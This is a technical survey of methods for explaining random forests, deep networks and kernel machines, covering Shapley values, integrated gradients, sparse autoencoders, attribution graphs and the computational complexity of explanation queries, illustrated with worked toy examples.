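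TreeSHAP's values remain exact when a forest averages its trees. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so the algorithm can explain each tree separately and average the results. A feature that a tree never tests gets zero from that tree. Averaging the explanations doesn't work for a majority vote, which is not a sum. The forest trained on random draws from the two-condition data averages about 0.3 at (1,0), although its majority vote there is 0. TreeSHAP's values account for the 0.3, so they explain how divided the trees are rather than the final decision.

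Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people to divide credit in the tree where fever and cough together raise the risk. The most common answer was an equal split, which TreeSHAP also gives. But the two features are independent in that example, so the path-dependent and interventional versions of TreeSHAP agree. If people split the credit equally at (1,1) in the two-condition data, that would favour the interventional version.

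The evidence that TreeSHAP is useful for finding errors is stronger. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), researchers used it to explain the errors of a model that predicted the length of hospital procedures with gradient-boosted trees, which are trained one after another and added up to make a prediction. The researchers had deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the TreeSHAP values for one of the rooms changed clearly at that point. The method also uncovered a temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed.

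### Similar cases

A forest can also explain by example. The proximity of two cases is the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf. For example, half the trees in a forest might test x₁ first and half x₂ first, with all of them computing the two-condition function. The case (0,1) differs from both (0,0) and (1,1) in one feature. Its proximity to (0,0) is 0.5, because the trees that test x₁ first put both cases in the same leaf, but its proximity to (1,1) is 0. Proximity therefore reflects which differences affect the output.

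This simple definition counts trees that were trained on the cases, and those trees had already separated the cases by their known outputs. *Supervised Manifold Learning via Random Forest Geometry-Preserving Proximities* (2023) notes that this slightly exaggerates the separation between classes.

Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, define proximity more exactly. To explain a case, they use only the trees that did not train on it, and divide each tree's vote among the training points in the leaf that the case reaches. They prove that a vote weighted by these proximities equals the forest's out-of-bag prediction. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) uses proximities to find typical cases, as well as similar cases with a different outcome.

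A bank could use such a list to show an applicant which past loans carried the most weight. But as with kernel machines, a case's weight doesn't show how the prediction would change if the case were removed and the forest retrained, since the trees might then split differently.

### One tree or a few rules

Each tree in a forest divides the input space into box-shaped regions and gives the same output throughout each one. The forest's vote is therefore also constant on box-shaped regions, so a single tree can compute it exactly if it is large enough. Vidal and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, present an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree. It uses dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and builds larger solutions from them.

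The smallest single tree that exactly reproduces the majority-vote forest trained on the two-condition data has two splits, however many trees the forest contains. Other forests are much harder to shrink. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) reports that the depth of the smallest tree can be as large as the sum of the depths of the forest's trees, which is 30 for ten trees of depth three. Finding the smallest tree takes a very long time for large problems, but a faster method can find an exact tree that may not be the smallest.

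Such a tree is a new representation of the same function, so any true statement about which inputs lead to which decisions applies to both. In this sense it explains the forest without replacing it. It omits how the forest's trees voted, so a narrow majority looks the same as a unanimous one. It can also be too large for a person to read, in which case its exactness is of little help.

There may also be more than one smallest tree. In the two-condition example, one tests x₁ first and the other tests x₂ first. Someone who assumes the first test is more important would draw opposite conclusions from two equally exact explanations.

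Vidal and Schiffer found that many regions of their trees served only to copy the forest and did not help classify cases. On six datasets, pruning greatly simplified the trees without making their predictions worse. But a pruned tree no longer computes the forest's function. If a bank keeps the forest and shows people the pruned tree, the tree is a global surrogate and may differ from the forest on individual applicants. If the bank makes its decisions with the pruned tree instead, it has replaced the forest with another model, and the forest no longer needs to be explained.

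The SIRUS algorithm, described in *SIRUS* (2019), grows a slightly modified forest, turns the regions of its trees into simple rules, and keeps the rules that appear most often. It then removes redundant rules and combines the rest into a new model. A version for numerical outputs, described in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020), was about as accurate as the best existing rule-learning algorithms and produced shorter lists of rules that changed much less when the data changed. These results are a good reason to use the rules as a model, but they don't show that the rules describe an ordinary forest trained on the same data.

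Even a short list of rules can suggest the wrong logic. Suppose a list for the two-condition data has one rule per feature, each estimating 0.8 if the feature is 1 and 0 otherwise. Averaging the two rules gives 0.8 at (1,1), 0.4 at (1,0) and (0,1), and 0 at (0,0). With a cutoff of 0.5, the averaged rules make the same decisions as the two-split tree. But a reader of the rules would see two separate contributions that add up, instead of the requirement shown in the tree that both conditions hold for a loan.

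## How are deep networks explained?

Methods for explaining deep networks use gradients and the values that the network's units take as it processes an input, because a network has no readable tests like those in a tree and no stored cases like those in a kernel machine. Some methods score each input feature. Others try to work out what the units represent and how they produce the output.

### Gradients along a path

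Gradients work for networks as they do for kernel machines. For the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the gradient is 1 for both inputs at (1,1) and 0 for both at (0,0). But a gradient can miss an input that clearly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, called integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information:

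IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and x's attribution is ½ × 2 = 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough.

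Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients with axioms, properties they think any attribution should have. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients fail this requirement. Completeness is stronger and requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). Implementation invariance requires two networks to get the same scores if their outputs are equal for all inputs, even if the networks are built differently. Integrated gradients have all three properties.

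Other paths from the baseline to the input give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. They admit that averaging over several paths gives other acceptable methods, including Shapley values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proposes four other sets of axioms that only this method satisfies within certain classes of methods.

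The baseline is also a choice, and for images it is usually all black. With that baseline, a pixel that is black in the input gets a score of 0 because its value doesn't change along the path, even if the network relies on that pixel being black.

### Same decisions, different scores

Implementation invariance offers less protection than it seems to. The network ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) also computes the two-condition function, since it gives 1 at (1,1) and 0 at the other three yes/no inputs. Training on the ten data points would have no reason to prefer one of these networks to the other. To explain (1,1) from the baseline (0,0), integrated gradients follow the points (α, α). (The calculations here are our own.)

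- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a gradient of 0 until α = ½ and then a gradient of 1 for each input, so the scores are ½ and ½.
- ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) has a gradient of 0 until α = ⅔ and then gradients of 2 and 1, so the scores are ⅔ and ⅓.

This does not violate the axiom, because the networks differ between the yes/no inputs. At (0.6, 0.6), for example, the first outputs 0.2 and the second outputs 0. But an applicant either has a steady income or does not. So, as with the product-kernel values, two banks with identical lending rules could give different reasons for the same decision, here because their networks differ on inputs that no applicant can have. Shapley values with the reference point (0,0) are ½ and ½ for both networks.

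Sundararajan and colleagues share the concern that Shapley values rely on unrealistic combinations of features, but the same concern applies equally to the points on a straight line. Although a photograph at 30% brightness is possible, a yes/no answer cannot be 30% yes.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which also explains kernel machines rewritten as networks, starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then among the units below those, until it reaches the inputs. In its simplest form, unit i receives

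Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] · Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the share already assigned to unit j in the layer above, aᵢ is the output of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. Each unit below gets credit in proportion to what it contributed. This version ignores the constants in the network, while others give them a share too.

The result can depend on how the network is built. A third network, ReLU(x₁ − ReLU(1 − x₂)), gives the same output as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) for all inputs between 0 and 1. At (1,1), its inner unit outputs 0, so that unit gets no credit and neither does x₂, the only input that feeds it.

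| Network | Integrated gradients at (1,1) | Relevance propagation at (1,1) | Shapley values at (1,1), reference (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) | ⅔, ⅓ | ⅔, ⅓ | ½, ½ |
| ReLU(x₁ − ReLU(1 − x₂)) | ½, ½ | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to a failure of the chain rule, which guarantees that the gradients of successive layers combine to the same total however a function is divided into layers. Relevance propagation in effect replaces gradients with differences over large steps, for which the chain rule doesn't hold in general, so its results can depend on the division. They consider this dependence a serious fault because training can arrive at either form of a function by accident. It doesn't always appear, however. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that one common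 version of the method equals the gradient times the input in ReLU networks without bias terms.

Researchers still use relevance propagation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for October describes a tool for finding which concepts a language model represents in its middle layers. Part of the method is to work backwards through the model with relevance propagation instead of ordinary gradients.

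### Do the pictures depend on the network?

For image networks, attributions are usually saliency maps, pictures that highlight the important pixels. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. They ran the test on networks that classify photographs, clothing and handwritten digits.

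Plain gradients changed, as they should. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight regions of an image. But guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave practically the same maps after everything the network had learned was removed. Guided backpropagation works like the plain gradient, except that it discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without any learning.

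With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their scores stayed similar. But when the signs of the scores were included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so features of the picture itself appear in the map.

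In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images of digits with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, which a person could easily take for a sensible explanation.

In reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for trained networks and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) largely agreed with the original findings. Every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to random weights, and the rank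 correlation for integrated gradients dropped close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

The tests can show that a method is unsuitable for finding a network's faults, at least on a given kind of data. Passing them is weaker evidence that a method is suitable, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent them.

### Sparse autoencoders

Attributions describe how inputs relate to the output but not what happens in between. Examining single units often doesn't reveal this either, because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern across units. A layer with two units could represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart, provided the concepts rarely occur together.

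A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a second network, trained on the values that one layer of the first network takes over a large collection of texts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard form. For a vector x of these values, it computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c.

The directions d₁, …, dₘ are the candidate concepts, usually called features, and zⱼ measures how active feature j is. (These are internal features, not input features such as income.) Training minimises

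‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ),

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct x while keeping most of the z values at zero. A language model then reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a description of it. To score the description, researchers measure how well someone, usually another language model, can use it to predict where the feature is active.

People choose the layer, the texts, the number of features, the penalty λ and the model that writes the descriptions. The network being explained determines none of these. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that two autoencoders that behave similarly don't necessarily contain the same features.

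### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how they produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced a way to connect features. A modern language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, and blocks of ordinary units like those in the networks above. Ameisen and colleagues trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate these blocks with sparse features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model".

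For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement had ten million features and chose the same next word (or part of a word) as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy cases, in which the original was over 80% confident. To explain a particular text, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add unexplained "error" terms that correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong. They also freeze the attention patterns at the original model's values. The adjusted model then gives exactly the original output on that text, but this match is guaranteed by construction, so it is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

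The explanation is a graph in which each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another. The full graph can have millions of arrows. By default, an algorithm removes about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, and people then group similar features by hand. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for its first letter, and from there to the answer.

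The graph doesn't explain the frozen attention patterns. After a passage about visiting Aunt Sally, the model completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally" but not how the model found it. The explanation also depends on the choice of features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve texts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew, so the level of detail in an explanation depends partly on the transcoder size that researchers choose.

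Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features and measuring the effects in the original model. The graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later and much worse many layers later. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring such features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

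A replacement model can match the original's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the original computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this with a small hand-built network. The network takes four yes/no inputs and outputs 1 if the first two differ and the last two also differ. It compares the members of each pair in its first layer and combines the results in its second. The transcoder reproduced every value perfectly but used no second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs directly to the answer.

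The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts, because an already active feature can contribute to later layers without adding much to the penalty. The evidence from real language models is less direct. In Gemma 2, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, whereas with a separate transcoder for each layer they were spread evenly. One reader asked whether the missing step matters if the outputs are right. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task. That seems right, since explaining the function alone would not require a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that their method can't guarantee that the mechanisms match.

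### Features in random networks

If features reveal what a network has learned, features from an untrained network should be much worse. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They then scored descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder.

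The scores for random and trained models were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. They were near chance only in a control where the same word got a different random code each time it appeared. A random network still treats the same word the same way, so a feature such as "active on the word *the*" is easy to find and describe.

Heap and colleagues also found a difference between trained and random models that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts. In random models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few words. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found learned computation, and they stress that they are not claiming autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

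Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the autoencoder instead. In some versions, the directions stayed at or near their random starting values. In another, the patterns that activate each feature stayed random. The table compares these restricted autoencoders with fully trained ones.

| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
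| Reconstruction of the layer's values | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Keeping a direction close to its starting value still leaves some room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues let a direction drift as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above, which allows a component of up to 0.6 in any perpendicular direction.

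Their experiment with artificial data avoids this problem because they generated the data from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it found almost all of them when every direction was equally common. The type of autoencoder therefore affects which features people find, even when the reconstructions are equally good.

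Users of the method have not abandoned it. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool.

### How many circuits explain one answer?

A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to be responsible for some behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one circuit meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

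They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and an average of 536 ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR. A circuit can have many readings because the gate assigned to a unit depends on which of its values count as "on". For example, a unit that computes (x₁ + x₂)/2 outputs 0, ½, ½ and 1 on the four inputs. It is an AND gate if only 1 counts as "on", and an OR gate if ½ counts as well.

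Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places that behaved like their steps. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

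These are tiny networks, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether large language models behave the same way. They suggest stricter criteria, which would also require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They also consider a more relaxed view that accepts several explanations if each helps people predict and control the network.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined the question in real language models. The interpretability company Goodfire had removed 18 neurons from a model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of the correct "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons did not have this effect. Yavuz tested similar questions on smaller models. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with their values on a simpler question, whose answer was the intermediate step (Simba,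 in the riddle). This changed the models' preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases.

He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough, and sometimes a single one. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a weak preference for the correct answer, but in just 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.)

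Several sufficient subsets are less troubling than several conflicting algorithms. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, so one possible explanation is that many neurons push towards the same answer and changing enough of them changes the answer. Different groups of trees could likewise change the result of a close vote in a random forest. It would therefore be a mistake to present one sufficient subset of neurons as *the* circuit.

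Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that the effect of switching neurons off depends on how it is done. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held for new questions. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. Their values were nearly the same for every question, so they could hardly have carried information about any particular city. Setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the rest of the network needed.

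Two leading groups have turned away from trying to explain networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse engineering to specific problems on which researchers can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards detecting unwanted behaviour and finding its causes. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people increasingly need to look inside them.

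## Does a model's family settle how hard it is to explain?

Kernel machines, random forests and deep networks each have their own explanation methods, but a model's family doesn't settle how hard it is to explain. People can often rewrite a model from one family as a model from another, and the new model is usually still hard to explain. A network rewritten as a tree, for example, usually becomes either a very large tree or one whose parts are hard to interpret.

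### Networks and forests as kernel machines

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, follows a network's output through training. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and each training point zᵢ contributes its own part of every step. That part also changes the output at any other input x. The change is large if x and zᵢ depend on the same weights in the same way, which the product of their gradients measures. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

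f(x) = f₀(x) + a₁K(x, z₁) + … + aₙK(x, zₙ), with K(x, z) = ∫ ∇f(x) · ∇f(z) dt,

where f₀ is the network before training, ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output at x with respect to the weights, and the integral runs along the path that the weights take. Domingos calls K the path kernel. For a linear model, ∇f(x) is simply x, so K is the ordinary linear kernel times a constant.

The formula is exact only for infinitely small steps, and Domingos leaves open how well it holds when the steps are large. A bigger problem is that the coefficients change with the input x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses the same coefficients for every input. Here aᵢ averages how sensitive the loss was to the model's output on point i during training, weighted by that point's similarity to x at each moment. Almost any function can be written in this form if its coefficients may change with the input. The theorem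 is therefore informative only because it gives a formula for the coefficients, and computing them requires the weights from every step of training, not just the last.

Domingos argues that the result makes networks much more interpretable because their weights are a superposition of training examples. The result does split the change that training made to a prediction into contributions from each training example. But the path kernel compares gradients with one entry per weight, possibly millions in all, so a reader of those contributions would not know why two cases count as similar. With an RBF kernel, similarity at least depends on the distance between inputs.

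Forests also define a kernel, namely the proximity of two cases, the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf. Scornet (2015), in *Random forests and kernel methods*, credits Breiman with first noticing the link. Scornet studies a model that averages the recorded outputs yᵢ, weighted by proximity:

f(x) = [y₁K(x, z₁) + … + yₙK(x, zₙ)] / [K(x, z₁) + … + K(x, zₙ)].

If every leaf holds one training point, the denominator is 1 and the formula equals the forest's average. The forest is then a kernel machine whose fixed weights are the recorded outputs. With one to five points per leaf, Scornet's bound allows the forest's output to be up to five times the formula's, although the two were about equally accurate in his experiments.

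Scornet finds the kernel K very difficult to write as an explicit formula because the trees choose their splits from the training data. In practice, computing the similarity of two cases requires running both through every tree, so the kernel machine still contains the whole forest.

### Networks as trees

A ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once we know which units do which, the whole network reduces to one weighted sum of the inputs. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, uses this to turn a network into a tree that tests the units one after another. Each test checks whether a weighted sum of the inputs is positive, and each leaf holds the weighted sum that the network computes for inputs that reach it. The tree gives exactly the same output as the network. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for every feedforward ReLU network.

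This can make a network easier to read. For example, the network ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which has a misleading weight of −1 on x₂, has a tree with two tests and four leaves.

| x₁ > 0? | x₁ − x₂ > 0? | Output at the leaf | Yes/no inputs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | x₂ | (1,0) |
| Yes | No | x₁ | (1,1) |
| No | Yes | x₂ − x₁ | None |
| No | No | 0 | (0,1) and (0,0) |

Removing the leaf that no input reaches leaves the familiar two-split tree that tests x₁ first.

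Aytekin did the same with a network of four hidden units trained to compute x². Its tree had 16 leaves, but no input could reach 11 of them. For example, one test checked whether x was below 0.32 after an earlier test had found it below −1.16. The remaining five leaves showed that the network had not learned the symmetry of x², and that its output followed a straight line below −1.16 and above 1, becoming less accurate as x moved further out.

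Larger networks produce unmanageable trees, because each hidden unit can double the number of leaves. A first layer of 64 units gives up to 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 quintillion. Pruning may remove many of them, but only after someone identifies which are impossible. If the network uses a smooth nonlinear activation function instead of ReLU, the tree becomes infinitely wide. The tests in these trees also combine many inputs at once, unlike a simple test such as "is income above 30,000?".

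The exponential gap can also favour the network. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M neurons are enough to represent a tree of this kind with 2ᴹ leaves, so 20 neurons can represent a tree with over a million leaves.

### Five questions about a prediction

A fair comparison of the families has to account for model size. Complexity theory does this by measuring how the time needed to answer a question grows with the size of the problem. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) apply it to explainability queries, which are precisely stated questions about a prediction. For a given query, they count one class of models as more interpretable than another if the query falls into a strictly easier complexity class for the first.

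The inputs and outputs in this work are mostly yes/no. Five queries have received the most attention:

- Checking a sufficient reason: do these features, at their current values, guarantee the decision whatever the other features are?
- Smallest sufficient reason: is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?
- Smallest change: would changing at most k features reverse the decision?
- Counting: if some features stay fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to a "yes"?
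- Shapley value: what is a feature's Shapley value for this prediction?

The table gives the answers for the two-condition function. The Shapley values assume that x₁ and x₂ are independent and that each has a 50% chance of being 1, so they differ from the values for the ten data points.

| Query | At (1,1) | At (1,0) | At (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is x₁ alone a sufficient reason? | No | No | Yes |
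| Smallest sufficient reason | Both inputs | x₂ | Either input |
| Smallest change | Either input | x₂ | Both inputs |
| Outputs of 1 with x₁ fixed | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.125, −0.375 | −0.125, −0.125 |

These answers depend only on the function, but how long it takes to find them depends on the representation. The results use five complexity classes:

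- P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP contains yes/no problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time, given the right example. For the smallest change, the example is a changed input that reverses the decision.
- coNP contains problems for which one example can confirm a "no". A single counterexample is enough to refute a supposed sufficient reason.
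- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems for which even confirming a proposed solution can take a coNP check. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network is one of them.
- #P contains problems that ask how many such examples exist.

A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a problem that is hard for any of the last four classes, but nobody has proved it.

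### Trees and linear models swap places

The table combines results from Barceló and colleagues with those from *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025). The linear models are classifiers, so they include linear support vector machines, but the table does not cover RBF machines.

| Query | One tree | One linear model | Ensemble of trees or linear models | ReLU network |
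|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley value | P | #P-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

This partly supports the common ranking of the families. A network is never easier to explain than a single tree or linear model, and for most queries it is harder. But a forest is in the same classes as a network on every row, and between trees and linear models, neither is easier overall.

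The smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for a linear model than for a decision tree. In a linear model, each feature changes the score by a fixed amount, so an algorithm can add the features with the largest effect until the others can no longer reverse the decision. In a tree, the chosen features have to rule out every leaf with the opposite decision. One feature may rule out several leaves, and finding the smallest set that rules out all of them is a hard covering problem.

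Counting the inputs that a model classifies as "yes" is easier for decision trees than for linear models. Every input to a tree reaches exactly one leaf, so an algorithm can count the inputs that reach each "yes" leaf and add up the counts. For a linear model, the algorithm has to count the combinations of weights that pass a threshold, and the only known exact methods become very slow when the weights have many digits.

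Both differences are smaller in practice than they look. Barceló and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can approximate the count for a linear model to within any chosen percentage, which is not possible for networks under standard assumptions. For a single tree, it is easy to find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, though it may not be the smallest one. The procedure starts with all the features and removes each in turn if the rest still guarantee the decision.

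The results also show why rewriting a network as a tree does not avoid the problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for trees runs in time polynomial in the tree's size, and a tree with 2⁶⁴ leaves is far too large to process. These algorithms also assume that each test uses a single feature, but the tests in Aytekin's trees are linear models.

### Two linear models, or a few trees

Even an ensemble of two linear models can be hard to explain. Bassan and colleagues prove this with subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

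Suppose an ensemble consists of two linear models that use the same five yes/no features, with weights 31, 47, 58, 74 and 96. One model outputs 1 if the weights of the features present add up to more than 163, and the other outputs 1 if they add up to less. In Bassan and colleagues' definition a tie counts as 1, so the ensemble outputs 0 only when the total is exactly 163. To find out whether that ever happens, we have to check whether any of the weights add up to 163. Here they do, since 31 + 58 + 74 = 163. This takes a minute with five numbers, but no known method is fast in every case with hundreds of long numbers.

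With just two linear models, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete and finding the smallest change is NP-complete. With just five, finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The two-model example becomes easy, however, if all the weights are small whole numbers, because a computer can then keep a table of the possible totals.

For tree ensembles, by contrast, Bassan and colleagues show that with any fixed number of trees, every query takes polynomial time except finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree. The ensemble gives the same output to all inputs that reach the same leaf in each tree, so an algorithm can cover the whole function by going through every combination of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which is manageable. Ten such trees have 10²⁰, so the method is practical only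 for a handful of trees and is useless for an ordinary forest of 500.

With many trees, all five queries stay hard even if the size of each tree has a fixed limit. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. That is reasonable advice for someone who needs exact answers from a computer, but a person who wants to read the trees may well prefer the shallow ones.

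Combining networks adds no such difficulty, because an ensemble of networks is a network that is only moderately larger. But depth can matter, as Barceló and colleagues prove that the smallest change is easier to find for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. The proof applies only to networks whose weights have limited precision, and it relies on a further unproved assumption about complexity classes.

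### Why TreeSHAP is fast anyway

According to the table, computing Shapley values for a tree ensemble's vote is #P-hard. TreeSHAP can compute Shapley values exactly for a thousand trees in a fraction of a second because it explains the trees' averaged score instead.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, if the features are independent, computing a model's Shapley values is as hard as computing its average output. For a forest's score, that average can be computed one tree at a time. For its vote, the average is the share of inputs that win a majority, and finding that share is a counting problem that can't be split up by tree.

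A forest of three trees illustrates the difference. The first outputs x₁, the second outputs x₂ and the third always outputs 0. Their majority vote is the two-condition function, but their average is (x₁ + x₂)/3. With the ten data points as reference data, the interventional Shapley values at (1,0) are

- for the averaged score: 0.17 for x₁ and −0.17 for x₂
- for the vote: 0.05 for x₁ and −0.45 for x₂.

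The first pair is easy to compute however many trees there are, but a rejected applicant probably wants to know about the decision.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, confirm the pattern for several value functions. Interventional Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for tree ensembles that output a number, but are computationally hard for ensembles that output a class, even when the value function uses a single reference point. Marzouk and colleagues use "soft voting" for ensembles that output the averaged score, which is the easy case. Bassan and colleagues use the term for ensembles that apply a threshold after averaging, which makes the problem hard again.

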